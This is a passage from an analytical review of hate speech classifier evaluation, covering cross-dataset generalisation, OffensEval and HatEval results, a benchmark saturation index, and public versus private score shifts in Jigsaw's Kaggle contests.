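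Nine of those 30 low scores come from training on one dataset, by Gomez and colleagues, and two of the nine are below 33. On a balanced test, a classifier can score below 33 only if it is wrong more often than right. One of Jaf and Barakat's tables lists 82 percent of this dataset's posts as hateful and another lists 18 percent, so the labels may have been reversed at some point.

### Does a higher home score mean a higher away score?

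For anyone choosing a system from a leaderboard, whether the systems stay in the same order on a new dataset matters more than how far their scores drop. Few of these experiments can show this. Swamy and colleagues compared four systems trained and tested on the same dataset, and BERT came first on all four datasets, but they tested only BERT on datasets it wasn't trained on. Jaf and Barakat used the same BERT model throughout, so their results can rank training datasets but not systems.

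Even so, their results show no sign that a dataset with a high home score is a good one to train on. Spearman's rank correlation runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. Between home scores and average away scores it is −0.18, or −0.62 without the suspect Gomez dataset. With so few datasets, neither figure differs significantly from zero. Davidson's dataset came first at home and sixth away, while a Reddit dataset by Vidgen and colleagues came ninth at home and second away. The dataset that came second at home had only about 120 test posts.

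The experiment by Gröndahl and colleagues allows one useful comparison between systems, because they trained both the CNN+GRU and the LSTM on Waseem and Hovy's tweets:

| Tested on | CNN+GRU | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy (home) | 83 | 78 |
| Wikipedia attacks | 14 | 23 |
| Davidson | 28 | 33 |
| Refugees and Muslims | 44 | 47 |

The CNN+GRU leads by 5 points when tested on the dataset it was trained on and loses on every other dataset, but both systems did so badly on the other datasets that their order there means little. The researchers also trained a logistic regression and a small neural network on the same Wikipedia comments, and these two scored within a point of each other on both the Wikipedia comments and the other datasets. Yin and Zubiaga note that the study did not otherwise keep the type of model constant across its tests.

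Antypas and Camacho-Collados provide the best evidence that a ranking of systems can hold on new data. They trained five systems, including BERTweet and TimeLMs, which are language models trained on Twitter text, on tweets pooled from many hate speech datasets. They then tested the systems on new tweets from International Women's Day and the International Day Against Homophobia, Transphobia and Biphobia in 2022.

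| System | Average macro F1 on 12 existing test sets | Macro F1 on the new tweets |
|---|---|---|
| TimeLMs | 70.7 | 63.7 |
| BERTweet | 70.1 | 61.0 |
| RoBERTa | 69.7 | 56.2 |
| BERT | 67.9 | 50.7 |
| Support vector machine | 61.2 | 46.7 |

The models rank in the same order on the home test sets and the new tweets, and three of the four gaps between neighbours are wider on the new tweets. However, the home score is an average over 12 test sets, so it is much steadier than a score on one small benchmark. The order also depended on the training data. When RoBERTa and TimeLMs were trained on a mixed sample of only 1,146 tweets, TimeLMs still scored slightly higher on the home test sets (64.0 against 62.8), but RoBERTa scored higher on the new tweets (78.3 against 70.6). RoBERTa's 78.3 is also 22 points higher than its score on the new tweets after training on all 58,213 tweets, which is strange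 enough to cast doubt on conclusions drawn from this one new test set.

Yin and Zubiaga found a similar pattern in the wider literature. BERT and ALBERT tended to do best both on the dataset they were trained on and on others, but a support vector machine or fastText sometimes beat BERT on a new dataset. They also warn that few studies compare several models on the same datasets. Large gaps between generations of models therefore usually seem to carry over to new datasets. Nobody has shown this for the leads of a point or two that usually separate neighbours on a leaderboard.

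Even versions of a model from a single training run can rank differently depending on the measure. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) followed a small BERT model as it trained on Civil Comments, a set of online comments labelled for toxicity. Overall accuracy and accuracy on the group of comments where the model did worst peaked at different points in training. A team that keeps the version with the best overall accuracy may therefore discard one that is more accurate on difficult groups. The conflict was minimal when training left BERT unchanged and only fitted a simple classifier to its output.

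### Definitions, sampling, artifacts or weak models

Differing definitions account for part of the drops. Gröndahl and colleagues ran their classifiers on tweets from Davidson's dataset that the labellers had judged offensive but not hate speech. Four of the five classifiers flagged 60 to 77 percent of them. These flags counted as errors, but they would have been correct under Swamy and colleagues' merging rule. The fifth classifier flagged only 11 percent, but it hadn't learned to tell offensive tweets from hate speech. Its vocabulary was so small that it failed to recognise more than 40 percent of the words in a typical tweet, and it treated unknown words as a sign that a tweet was harmless.

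Differing definitions can't be the whole explanation, because scores can also fall sharply within a single dataset. Züfle, Dankers and Titov (2023), in *Latent Feature-based Data Splits to Improve Generalisation Evaluation*, took 22,317 Reddit posts labelled under one scheme and grouped them by how a trained language model represented them internally. They put the groups furthest from the rest in the test set and kept the share of hateful posts the same as in the training set. The F1 for hateful posts was about 82 for all four models with a random split, but mostly between 0 and 25 with the new split.

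The training posts were still useful, since on a second dataset, models trained on such a split did about as well as usual on ordinary held-out posts. The split shows that a large drop doesn't require a change of definition. But Züfle and colleagues designed it to be close to the worst case, so it doesn't show how much of an ordinary cross-dataset drop is caused by something other than differences in definition. They found no simple property of the posts, such as their keywords, that explained the difficulty.

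Sampling is another likely cause, since dataset builders search for different words and topics. Antypas and Camacho-Collados compared training on the best single dataset with training on the same number of tweets from a mixture. On their new tweets, training on the mixture gave scores 7 to 25 points higher for all five systems. The gain can't come from more data, but it could come partly from varied definitions, since a mixture varies those as well as the topics.

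Swamy and colleagues suggest that models trained on either Founta's dataset or OLID do well on the other because the two contain similar tweets. They searched both for the terms used to collect OLID and found about 12,200 matches in OLID but only 6,600 in Founta's dataset, which is seven times larger. This overlap is modest, so the good results are probably due at least as much to Founta's tweets being easy to classify.

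They also argue that datasets with a higher share of abusive posts are better for training, but their table offers limited support for this. The classifier trained on Davidson's mostly abusive tweets has the highest average away score, 76.4, but the one trained on OLID, where a third of the tweets are abusive, averages 75.8. Wiegand and colleagues found that the datasets with the fewest abusive posts generalised best. Yin and Zubiaga report that Fortuna and colleagues could not confirm any effect of class proportions.

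Dataset artifacts should lower scores on other datasets most when they are strong in the training data. The results for Waseem and Hovy's dataset fit this. Training on it gave the worst average score on other datasets of the four in Swamy and colleagues' experiment, and the eighth best of ten in Jaf and Barakat's. But almost all the hateful tweets that Swamy and colleagues could still download were labelled sexist, so the narrow topic could also explain their result.

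Weak models also explain some of the drops, although Gröndahl and colleagues found in 2018 that simple and complex models performed almost equally well. In the pooled experiment by Antypas and Camacho-Collados, the support vector machine was 9.5 points behind TimeLMs on the existing test sets and 17 points behind on the new tweets. Comparing the models only on the existing test sets would have understated TimeLMs' advantage on unfamiliar posts.

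### Why a drop does not show adaptive overfitting

None of these results measures how much anyone gained by tuning on the test posts. In Recht and colleagues' decomposition, that gain is part of the difference between a test set and the population it came from. A cross-dataset test also changes the population, which usually shifts the score by much more. Swamy and colleagues' test set from Waseem and Hovy's data has about 2,200 tweets, so the standard error of a 90 percent accuracy score is 0.6 points, and tuning like that in the Delft experiments would add at most about 0.6 points. Cross-dataset testing cannot isolate a false gain that small when it can also show a 14-point rise because the new tweets are easier.

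Testing a long series of systems on a second dataset would not show whether the newer ones had overfit the first dataset's test set. Suppose each new system beats the last on the first dataset, but the newest lose their lead on the second. They may have adapted to the first dataset's test posts, or they may have become better at exploiting an artifact in its training posts, such as the habits of one prolific author. New posts from the first dataset's source would distinguish these explanations, because the artifact would still help there but the gain from adapting to the test posts would disappear.

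### What large language models changed

*LLMs and Finetuning* (Nasir, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) reports the most striking early results for large language models, but they are also the least believable. The study used LLaMA and Vicuna, each with seven billion parameters, to turn each post into 4,096 numbers, then trained a small classifier on the numbers for 2,000 posts from one dataset. For each of nine datasets, the best F1 from a classifier trained on a different dataset was between 95 and 100. Scores should not be this high when the datasets' builders disagree about what hate is.

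Nasir and colleagues suspect contamination for three of the datasets, where home scores were also nearly perfect. They fine-tuned versions of LLaMA and Vicuna on 1,000 posts from every dataset, so no test set was really new for those versions. The home tests used whole datasets, including the 2,000 training posts.

Nasir and colleagues fed each post to the language model in a format with fields for the instruction, the input and the output, and during fine-tuning the output field held the correct label. If the test posts also had the label in that field, the classifier could have read the answer there. They warn about the validity and reproducibility of the results.

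Later work found smaller but more plausible gains. *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* (2025) tested embedding models, which turn text into numerical representations, on hate expressed without slurs. Larger models did better on unfamiliar datasets. NV-Embed did best in these cross-dataset tests, gaining about 20 points after training on a collection of implicit hate. But when fine-tuned models were tested on the same dataset they were trained on, Jasper and Stella did best, both on that collection and on a second dataset. A leaderboard based on same-dataset scores would have put the wrong model first for anyone planning to use it on other data.

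In zero-shot classification, a language model is prompted without any labelled examples. It isn't trained on a particular hate speech dataset, so it can't learn that dataset's artifacts. It can still apply a different definition of hate from the labellers' unless the prompt states theirs, and it may have seen the public test posts during its original training.

*The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection* (2026) argues that prompting doesn't close the gap between datasets. It cites Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, who found that zero-shot models matched fine-tuned ones on some hate speech benchmarks, and Edwards and Camacho-Collados, who found that smaller fine-tuned models beat prompted ones on most of 16 text classification datasets. It also cites Fasching and Lelkes, who found that moderation systems based on different language models often make inconsistent decisions.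 These studies tested models older than the best ones of late 2026, so they are weak evidence of how large the gap is now.

Fine-tuning on many tasks looks more promising. *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) trained a language model called HIPPO to follow instructions for a range of hate speech tasks. HIPPO matched and often beat the best specialised classifiers, and could also handle tasks it was not trained on. Antypas and Camacho-Collados found a similar benefit from mixed training data with much smaller models.

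Artificial training posts can also add variety. *PersonaHate* (2026) had language models write hate speech as different invented people, and trained classifiers on it. The best classifier for each benchmark scored an F1 above 70 on three of four benchmarks with different labelling schemes. One of the four also consists of text by language models, so it is a weaker test of whether the classifiers can handle posts by real people. Choosing the best classifier separately for each benchmark also inflates the result, because a platform would have to pick one before labelling any of its own posts.

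## OffensEval and HatEval: two rankings on small test sets

Published rankings usually compare systems on the test set that came with the training data. SemEval, an annual natural language processing contest, produced two such rankings in 2019, one for detecting offensive tweets (OffensEval) and one for detecting hateful tweets (HatEval). In OffensEval, the leading systems' scores were too close for the test set to show which was best. In HatEval, about three quarters of the English entries scored lower than a coin toss would have.

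### The two contests

*SemEval-2019 Task 6* (Zampieri, Malmasi and colleagues, 2019) describes OffensEval and its dataset, the Offensive Language Identification Dataset (OLID). Two crowd workers labelled each tweet, and the organisers asked for a third opinion if the two disagreed. A tweet counts as offensive if it contains an insult, a threat or any profanity, so an ordinary complaint with a swear word is in the same class as abuse. About 800 teams signed up, and 104 entered the main task of separating offensive tweets from the rest.

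Systems in HatEval had to detect whether a tweet in English or Spanish expressed hate towards immigrants or women. In *SemEval-2019 Task 5*, Basile, Bosco and colleagues (2019) report that only about 10 percent of the tweets they labelled were hateful. They raised the share of hateful tweets to about 42 percent in both the training and test sets.

| | OffensEval | HatEval, English | HatEval, Spanish |
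|---|---|---|---|
| Training and development tweets | 13,240 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Test tweets | 860 | 3,000 | 1,600 |
| Offensive or hateful test tweets | 240 | 1,260 | 660 |
| Entries | 104 teams | 69 submissions | 39 submissions |
| Top five, macro F1 | 82.9, 81.5, 81.4, 80.8, 80.7 | 65.1, 57.1, 53.5, 53.5, 51.9 | 73.0, 73.0, 72.9, 72.7, 72.5 |
| Support vector machine baseline | 69.0 | 45.1 | 70.1 |
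| Program that flags nothing | 42 | 36.7 | 37.0 |

Neither report states how many submissions a team could make. OffensEval's organisers sent teams the results for each of their submissions at the end of the contest, and HatEval's test files came without labels. So teams probably had little chance to tune on test scores during the contests, although a team with several submissions could still benefit from its luckiest one.

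The OffensEval winner used BERT with default settings and two rounds of training, and seven of the top ten teams also used BERT. The organisers' best baseline, a convolutional neural network, scored 80.0, and only nine of the 104 teams beat it.

OffensEval also had two smaller tasks. In one, systems had to decide whether an offensive tweet was aimed at anyone, and only 27 of the 240 test tweets were not. Half of the macro F1 depends on those 27 tweets, and each is worth 3.7 points of recall. A team with a keyword filter won this task with a score of 75.5 but came 76th in the main one. The team that came third in the main task finished last here. The tasks differ enough that skill may explain some of this, but with 27 tweets luck could explain a lot of it too. Zampieri and colleagues acknowledge that the test set is small, particularly for the two extra tasks. The next year's contest, described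 in *SemEval-2020 Task 12* (2020), used larger test sets for every task.

### A saturation index for OffensEval

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studies 60 language-model benchmarks and proposes a way to measure saturation. It distinguishes saturated benchmarks from stagnated ones, whose top scores may be far from any ceiling.

Their index compares the first-placed score, s₁, with the fifth-placed score, s₅:

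$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\sqrt{\dfrac{s_1(1-s_1)}{m} + \dfrac{s_5(1-s_5)}{m}}}, \qquad S = e^{-R^2}$$

R is the gap between the two scores divided by its standard error, and m is the "effective" size of the test set. S is 1 if first and fifth place are tied, and it approaches 0 as R grows. Akhtar and colleagues call values below 0.01 very low, up to 0.3 low, up to 0.7 moderate, up to 0.9 high, and 0.9 or above very high. The index uses the best observed score as the ceiling, so the top systems are always near it. In practice, S measures only whether their scores are similar and cannot be used to distinguish saturation from stagnation.

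Under ordinary sampling theory, m would equal n, the number of test items. The study's default is the square root of n, because its benchmarks range from a few dozen to several hundred thousand items and the largest would otherwise dominate the results.

For OffensEval this choice decides the verdict. The gap between first and fifth place is 2.2 points. With all 860 tweets, its standard error is 1.86 points, R is 1.18 and S is 0.25. The square root of 860 is about 29. With 29 tweets, the standard error is 10.1 points, R is 0.22 and S is 0.95. The same five scores show low saturation by one calculation and very high saturation by the other. The same formula gives these results for HatEval and for MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems that Akhtar and colleagues use as a worked example:

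| Leaderboard | Gap, first to fifth | S with √n | S with n |
|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval | 2.2 points | 0.95 (very high) | 0.25 (low) |
| HatEval, English | 13.2 points | 0.14 (low) | below 0.001 (very low) |
| HatEval, Spanish | 0.5 points | 1.00 (very high) | 0.90 (very high) |
| MATH-500 | 1.0 points | 0.92 (very high) | 0.14 (low) |

Only the Spanish contest stays in the same category whether the index uses n or its square root. In the study itself, 11 of the 60 benchmarks (18.3 percent) stay in the same category. Their order changes much less, with a rank correlation of 0.92 between the two versions. The index is therefore more useful for comparing benchmarks than for deciding whether any one of them is saturated.

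The scale cannot be taken at face value with either choice of m. If OffensEval had only 29 test tweets, a 20-point gap between first and fifth place would be within the margin of error. So would the winner's 14-point lead over the support vector machine, which is clearly wrong for 860 tweets. With m equal to n, the category names are misleading. The study treats two systems as alike when R is below 1.96, which corresponds to any S above about 0.02. OffensEval's top five are therefore statistically alike, although its S of 0.25 falls in the scale's "low" saturation category. Even five equally good systems with independent errors would have an R of about 1.64 on average, which gives an S of only 0.07.

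The winning score of 82.9 has a confidence interval of plus or minus 2.5 points by the standard formula for sampling error, and the scores of the second to seventh teams all lie within it. The winner's lead over fifth place is 2.2 points, with a margin of 3.6. Zampieri and colleagues' report doesn't include the predictions needed for a paired test, but by Wang's rule of thumb the paired margin would be about 2.5 points, still slightly more than the lead.

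These margins are a little too narrow for macro F1. A system that caught 168 of the 240 offensive tweets and wrongly flagged 40 of the other 620 would have a macro F1 of about 83, like the winner, with a margin of about 2.9 points. The winner led the organisers' own neural network by 2.9 points too, so even that result is borderline.

The top ten teams are spread over 3.1 points. If ten systems were equally good and their errors had a correlation of 0.36, the figure Møllersen and Holsbø took from image classifiers, chance alone would spread them over about 3.2 points. The errors of the seven BERT systems are probably more correlated than that, so a small part of the spread may reflect real differences. OffensEval is good evidence that the best systems of 2019 beat a support vector machine, but it provides almost no evidence about the order of the top ten.

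The leaders' scores were already this close when the organisers announced the results, before anyone could reuse the test set, so overfitting from years of reuse can't be the reason. A small test set and a field of similar systems are enough to explain the narrow gaps.

### What the study of 60 benchmarks found

With the default setting, Akhtar and colleagues found that 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated (S of at least 0.7), including 14 with an S of at least 0.9. Age and test-set size were the most consistent predictors of saturation in their joint analysis. They found saturation in 42.9 percent of benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5 percent of those more than five years old, though this trend was not statistically significant on its own. The number of citations made no clear difference once they accounted for age.

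Larger test sets had lower values of S, partly because of how S is calculated. For the same gap between first and fifth place, more items give a smaller standard error and so a lower S. The result is still useful to benchmark designers, because a larger test set can separate closer systems, but it isn't independent evidence that small benchmarks saturate sooner.

Private test sets did not visibly protect against saturation, but the study included only four, too few to test whether they do. If privacy made no difference and the general saturation rate were 29 in 60, there would be about a 7 percent chance that none of the four was saturated. Even that result would not have been statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level.

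None of the 60 benchmarks tests the detection of toxicity or hate speech. The closest is AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark whose risk categories come from regulations and company policies. The arithmetic of small test sets still applies to moderation, but the findings on benchmark age may not, because major developers report scores on most of the 60 for each new model, and moderation datasets seldom get that much attention.

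### Why HatEval scores were so low

HatEval's English results have the opposite problem. The winner led second place by 8 points, more than six standard errors, so the test set clearly separated the two systems. But the scores were low. The baseline, a linear support vector machine with weighted word counts and default settings, scored 45.1, while the median submission scored 45.0. Only 34 of the 69 submissions beat the baseline.

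Random guessing would score about 50. In a second task, systems had to get three labels right at once: whether the tweet was hateful, whether it targeted an individual, and whether it was aggressive. None of the 39 English submissions beat a baseline that gave every tweet the most common labels.

The systems had learned something, but most of them seem to have flagged far too many tweets. Basile and colleagues examined the 569 test tweets that all top three systems got wrong. Of these, 507 were harmless tweets that the systems had flagged, about 29 percent of all the harmless tweets in the test set. One was an affectionate tweet about the writer's mother that included the word "bitch". That word was one of the search terms that brought in the most tweets, so it appeared in harmless tweets as well as hateful ones.

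This kind of error lowers macro F1 sharply. Suppose a system catches 95 percent of the hateful tweets but lets only 20 percent of the harmless ones through. Its macro F1 is 47, lower than the coin's. Yet the average of those two percentages is 57.5, compared with 50 for the coin, so the system has some ability to tell the classes apart. If its outputs for each class follow bell curves of equal width, moving the cut-off until both error rates are equal would raise its macro F1 to 65, the winning score. Published macro F1 scores don't show whether the winner, a support vector machine running on sentence embeddings from Google, was better at detecting hate than its rivals or just ended up with a more suitable cut-off.

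### From development to test scores

Basile and colleagues give no development scores, but a later benchmark, *TweetEval* (Barbieri, Camacho-Collados and colleagues, 2020), made the comparison possible. It combined seven tweet classification tasks, including the main OffensEval task and the English HatEval task. Barbieri and colleagues trained six models on each task, chose the settings on a validation set and scored the models on the test set. The models included FastText and an LSTM, which are older and simpler than RoBERTa, and three versions of RoBERTa. One of these versions had extra training on 60 million tweets, and another was trained only on those tweets.

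| Model | HatEval, validation | HatEval, test | OffensEval, validation | OffensEval, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 73.1 | 36.7 | 72.7 | 52.3 |
| FastText | 71.7 | 50.6 | 70.0 | 73.4 |
| LSTM | 72.1 | 52.6 | 72.1 | 71.7 |
| RoBERTa | 76.5 | 46.6 | 77.1 | 79.5 |
| RoBERTa, extra training on tweets | 77.8 | 52.3 | 77.2 | 80.5 |
| RoBERTa, trained only on tweets | 74.3 | 46.9 | 76.1 | 77.1 |

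On HatEval, every model scored between 19 and 37 points lower on the test set than on the validation set. On OffensEval, five of the six models scored about the same on both sets or slightly better on the test set. The sixth, a support vector machine, lost 20 points. The organisers' own support vector machine had scored 69 on the same test, so the problem was probably specific to the TweetEval version.

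The order of the models changed as well. On OffensEval, the three RoBERTa versions took the top three places in the same order on both the validation and test sets, and the rank correlation between the sets over all six models is 0.77. On HatEval, the correlation is −0.14, and the LSTM rose from fifth on the validation set to first on the test set. Six models are too few to support firm conclusions from either correlation. Still, a HatEval system's validation score would have been little help in predicting how it would do in the contest.

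Barbieri and colleagues attribute the fall on HatEval mainly to the organisers collecting the tweets in different periods. They argue that the topics changed, which hurt systems "optimized towards the validation set". This explanation combines distribution shift and overfitting to the development set, two problems that should have very different effects.

Overfitting to the development set can explain only a small part of the fall. Barbieri and colleagues tried four learning rates and used the development score to decide when to stop training. A score of 76.5 on 1,000 tweets has a standard error of 1.3 points, so picking the best of four equally good settings would inflate it by about 1.4 points. Choosing when to stop might add a little more, but RoBERTa lost 30 points. Barbieri and colleagues also tuned the models the same way on OffensEval, where RoBERTa's score went up.

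The evidence for a shift is much better. Basile and colleagues collected most of their tweets between July and September 2018, but most of the training tweets about women came from an earlier collection for two contests on misogyny. Among hateful English tweets about women, 65 percent in the training set target an individual, compared with 81 percent in the test set. The share of hateful tweets is about 42 percent in both sets, so a change in the class balance can't be responsible.

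Antypas and Camacho-Collados included HatEval's own training tweets in their pool of training data, yet all five of their systems did better on HatEval's test tweets when trained on a single outside dataset instead. BERTweet scored 57.1 after training on the full pool of 58,213 tweets and 65.5 after training on 5,291 tweets from one outside dataset. HatEval's training tweets may therefore have hurt performance more than they helped. But the pool also contained many other datasets with their own definitions of hate, and any of them could have lowered the score.

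The difference in collection dates does not fully explain the low English scores either. The Spanish contest had the same organisers and labelling scheme, and Basile and colleagues do not limit their remark about the earlier collection to English. The content of the Spanish tweets also changed. Among hateful tweets about immigrants, the share targeting an individual rose from 14 percent in the training set to 32 percent in the test set. Yet the median Spanish score was 70.1, against 45.0 in English. Without Spanish development scores, we cannot tell how far the Spanish systems' scores fell, but a shift in content evidently need not push scores below those of a coin toss. The English classifiers probably learned to rely on particular words, such as the insults and hashtags among the search terms. That would be a dataset artifact, which distribution shift exposed when those words appeared in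 many harmless test tweets.

Testing the tuned models on new tweets from the training set's source would show how much of the fall could be due to overfitting. If the models still scored around 75, almost all of the fall would be due to the shift.

### Reuse since 2019

After the contests, both test sets became public along with their labels. Zampieri and colleagues report that Imperial College London and the University of Leeds ran student competitions on OLID, and that students at the University of Arizona used it in their coursework. TweetEval then made both sets part of a standard benchmark. Hidden labels no longer protected the test sets, so researchers could tune on the 860 OffensEval tweets as often as they liked.

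TweetEval's results show no sign of a false gain on OffensEval. The best model scored 81.6, below the winning 82.9 from 2019. Retraining the same model with different random seeds gave test scores with a standard deviation of up to 1.4 points, as large as the gap between first and second place in the contest. But Barbieri and colleagues tuned on validation data, so their results can't show what happened in papers that tuned on the test set.

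The HatEval test set has an outsized influence on TweetEval's overall ranking, which averages seven tasks. RoBERTa with extra training on tweets leads plain RoBERTa by 3.9 points overall. The runs that Barbieri and colleagues selected for this comparison scored 55.5 and 44.9 on HatEval, and that difference accounts for 1.5 of the 3.9 points. Validation score wasn't a reliable guide for selecting runs here, since the selected run scored above the three-run average on the HatEval test set for one RoBERTa version and below it for the other two.

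Papers that name the same dataset may also use different test sets. Antypas and Camacho-Collados list 2,739 test tweets for OLID, more than three times the official number, and count a tweet as hateful only if it is offensive towards a group. So their OLID scores are not comparable with the contest's. Their HatEval test set has 2,713 tweets, about 9 percent fewer than the original, probably because they removed near-duplicates.

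The current best scores are hard to establish. In June 2026 Wizwand, a website that collects benchmark results, listed 65.1 as the best macro F1 for abusive language detection on HatEval's test set, the same as the winning score from 2019. Under a separate heading for hate speech detection in English, it listed a best HatEval score of 28.4, lower than the 29.6 that a program would get by flagging every tweet. The site also omitted at least one result, the 65.5 that Antypas and Camacho-Collados reported in 2023. That score is too close to 65.1 to count as progress, and it comes from the slightly smaller set. For OffensEval, the 82.9 from 2019 is the highest score only within the contest and TweetEval's comparison a year later.

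These figures exclude the strongest language models of 2025 and 2026, so they don't show that detection has stalled for seven years. A high score from one of those models would need checking for contamination, since the labelled test tweets have been online since 2019. Even the TweetEval models may have seen some of the text. Two of them trained on tweets from May 2018 to August 2019, which includes the months when Basile and colleagues collected most of HatEval. That training used no hate labels, and both models still lost more than 25 points on the test set.

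## The Jigsaw and Hateful Memes contests: scores on a second, hidden test set

OffensEval and HatEval scored each system on a single test set, so nobody could have detected a false gain. Several other moderation contests scored the same systems on two test sets, a visible one during the contest and a hidden one at the end. The difference between the two scores is the closest thing this field has to a direct measurement of adaptive overfitting.

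For entrant i, that difference has three parts:

$$\text{visible score}_i - \text{hidden score}_i = d + a_i + e_i$$

Here d is how much easier the visible set is, which affects every entrant, a is the false gain from choosing models by their visible scores, and e is chance. We can learn little from one entrant's difference because it combines all three. With many entrants, simple untuned baselines give a rough estimate of d, and the scores of heavily tuned entries should drop more than those of the baselines.

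The leaders of Kaggle's public leaderboard should score slightly lower on the hidden test set even without tuning to the public scores, because the highest of many scores is likely to be partly luck. This effect should be stronger because the leaderboard shows each entrant's submission with the highest public score (Bönisch and Losaria, 2025, *Kaggle Chronicles*).

### Jigsaw's first three contests on Kaggle

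In Jigsaw's first contest, in 2018, entrants predicted the probability of each of six toxicity labels for comments from its Wikipedia dataset. The contest began with a data leak. Part of the data was already public, according to a participant's blog post, *Kaggle: Learning and Reflection from the Jigsaw Toxic Comment Classification Challenge*, so Jigsaw had to collect and label a new test set and extend the contest by a month. On 30 January 2018, Kaggle also changed the metric to the average of the AUCs for the six labels, according to a notice reproduced on another participant's project page, *toxic comments classification*.

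More than 4,500 teams took part. In a forum thread called *Kaggle NLP Competition*, one of them complained that people were overfitting to the public leaderboard and that many were using the same submission. The final scores gave little support to the first complaint. Mulyukov, Sheng and colleagues, in *Toxic Comment Classification Challenge*, list the winner's scores beside their own, and the other two participants published theirs:

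| System | Public AUC | Private AUC | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner | 0.9890 | 0.9885 | −0.0005 |
| Blog author's final ensemble | 0.9875 | 0.9872 | −0.0003 |
| Mulyukov and colleagues (1,074th place) | 0.9866 | 0.9858 | −0.0008 |
| Blog author's best single network | 0.9863 | 0.9857 | −0.0006 |
| Blog author's convolutional network | 0.9846 | 0.9835 | −0.0011 |
| Project page author | 0.9817 | 0.9801 | −0.0016 |
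| Blog author's linear model | 0.9813 | 0.9821 | +0.0008 |
| Blog author's decision trees | 0.9805 | 0.9792 | −0.0013 |

A private set that was slightly harder for most models would explain the scores in the table better than overfitting to the public leaderboard, which is the blog author's explanation for every lower private score. The final ensemble, the product of all the team's work, had the smallest drop. The decision trees, which the team tried and found weak, dropped four times as much. The linear model's score rose, although the team had tuned it from an initial public score of 0.9770.

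The estimate of how much of the winner's lead was real also depends on the baseline. The lead over the linear model shrank from 0.0077 on the public test set to 0.0064 on the private one, which could mean that a sixth of the public lead was not a real improvement. The lead over the decision trees grew from 0.0085 to 0.0093. Both changes are around a tenth of a point on a 100-point scale, and most of the winner's improvement over simple methods carried over to the hidden comments. The audit of 120 Kaggle contests by Roelofs and colleagues does not list this contest in its AUC table, so these figures add to its evidence.

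Small changes in score can still move a team a long way in the ranking. The winner's private AUC was only 0.0027 higher than that of Mulyukov and colleagues, who placed 1,074th, which averages about 40 places for every 0.0001. The blog author's team missed a gold medal by 0.0002. A drop of 300 places doesn't necessarily indicate serious overfitting, since a change in the fourth decimal place could cause it.

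The private score is also an imperfect measure of performance on new comments, because contestants had the text of all the test comments, though not the labels. The winning team used its models to predict labels for these comments, then trained on the predictions as if they were correct, a method called pseudo-labelling. The blog author reports that this raised the team's score from 0.9880 to 0.9885. Part of that gain may come from adapting to the vocabulary of the test comments. Comparing public and private scores would not reveal this, because pseudo-labelling uses both parts of the test set in the same way.

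Jigsaw's second contest, in 2019, used Civil Comments. The metric combined overall AUC with AUCs for comments that mention particular identity groups. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Jigsaw Unintended Bias in Toxicity Classification* lists 1,804,874 training comments and two test sets of 97,320 comments each, one for the public ranking and one for the private. At that size, an accuracy of 95 percent has a standard error of 0.07 percentage points. In the Delft experiments, choosing among 30 configurations added at most about one standard error, so ordinary tuning should hardly have mattered here. Even a gap of 0.2 points in accuracy between the two test sets would be larger than chance normally produces.

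The third contest, in 2020, attracted over 1,500 teams, according to ITMO University. It ranked them by AUC on comments in languages other than English. *Jigsaw Toxic Comment Kaggle*, a participant's write-up, lists 223,549 training comments in English, 8,000 validation comments in Turkish, Italian and Spanish, and 63,812 test comments in those three languages plus Portuguese, Russian and French. The public ranking used 30 percent of the test set, or about 19,000 comments. By this account, the final ranking used the whole test set rather than a separate private set. If so, the final scores included the comments that teams had been tuning on, and the drop from public to final score would show only 70 percent of any gain from overfitting.

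### The severity contest of 2021 and 2022

The ranking changed far more at the end of the fourth contest. Its task differed from that of the first three, according to Kaggle's overview, *Jigsaw Rate Severity of Toxic Comments*. Raters had compared pairs of Wikipedia comments and marked the more harmful one. Contestants scored about 14,000 comments for severity, and Kaggle checked how often the scores put a pair in the same order as the rater had, across several hundred thousand judgements. Jigsaw provided pairs for validation but no training data, so contestants had to build their own training sets from the earlier contests and other sources.

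*Top 1.7%: Jigsaw Rate Severity of Toxic Comments* (2022) is an account by a participant who came 40th of 2,302. The public ranking used 5 percent of the test data. Most of the top 50 in the private ranking had risen more than 1,000 places from their public positions.

Most of the final top 50 rose by more than 1,000 places between the public and private rankings, which is remarkable even for a small public test set. If the public ranking had contained no information about the private one, the top 50 would have been scattered at random over the 2,302 public places, and about 55 percent of them would have risen that far. The actual result is therefore roughly what a random public ranking would have produced. If public and private scores were normally distributed with a correlation of 0.3, only about 27 percent would have risen that far, and with a correlation of 0.5, about 11 percent. For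 more than half to rise that far, the correlation has to be below about 0.06.

Chance alone seems unlikely to explain the correlation of 0.06. If each of the 700 comments (5 percent of 14,000) counted as one independent judgement, a system that agreed with the raters 70 percent of the time would have a standard error of 1.7 points. The many pairs per comment probably make the true figure smaller. To produce a correlation of 0.06, noise in the public scores would have to be about 17 times as large as the real differences between teams, so those differences would be only about 0.1 points. That seems too small, because the participant's own models ranged from 65.1 to 70.1 percent agreement on the validation data. Teams' final entries would differ less than that, since teams submit their better models, but probably not 50 times less.

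A difference between the validation data and the test data can explain why validation scores were a poor guide to public scores, but it can't by itself explain why public scores were a poor guide to private ones. The participant found that validation and public scores were "essentially inversely related". Linear models based on word counts did well in public and badly on validation, and transformers, the family that includes BERT, did the reverse. If Kaggle had split the test set at random, a difference of this kind would have affected the public and private parts equally, and teams at the top of the public ranking would have stayed near the top of the private one.

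Adaptation to the leaderboard can produce a correlation near zero or below it between public and private results, if the public sample happened to favour linear models over transformers. Teams that followed the leaderboard would then have moved towards linear models. If the other 95 percent of the data favoured transformers, each such move would have improved a team's public rank and harmed its private one, and teams that trusted their validation scores would have overtaken it at the end. This explanation requires much less noise than pure chance does, because the sample favours a whole family of models at once and teams then choose that family.

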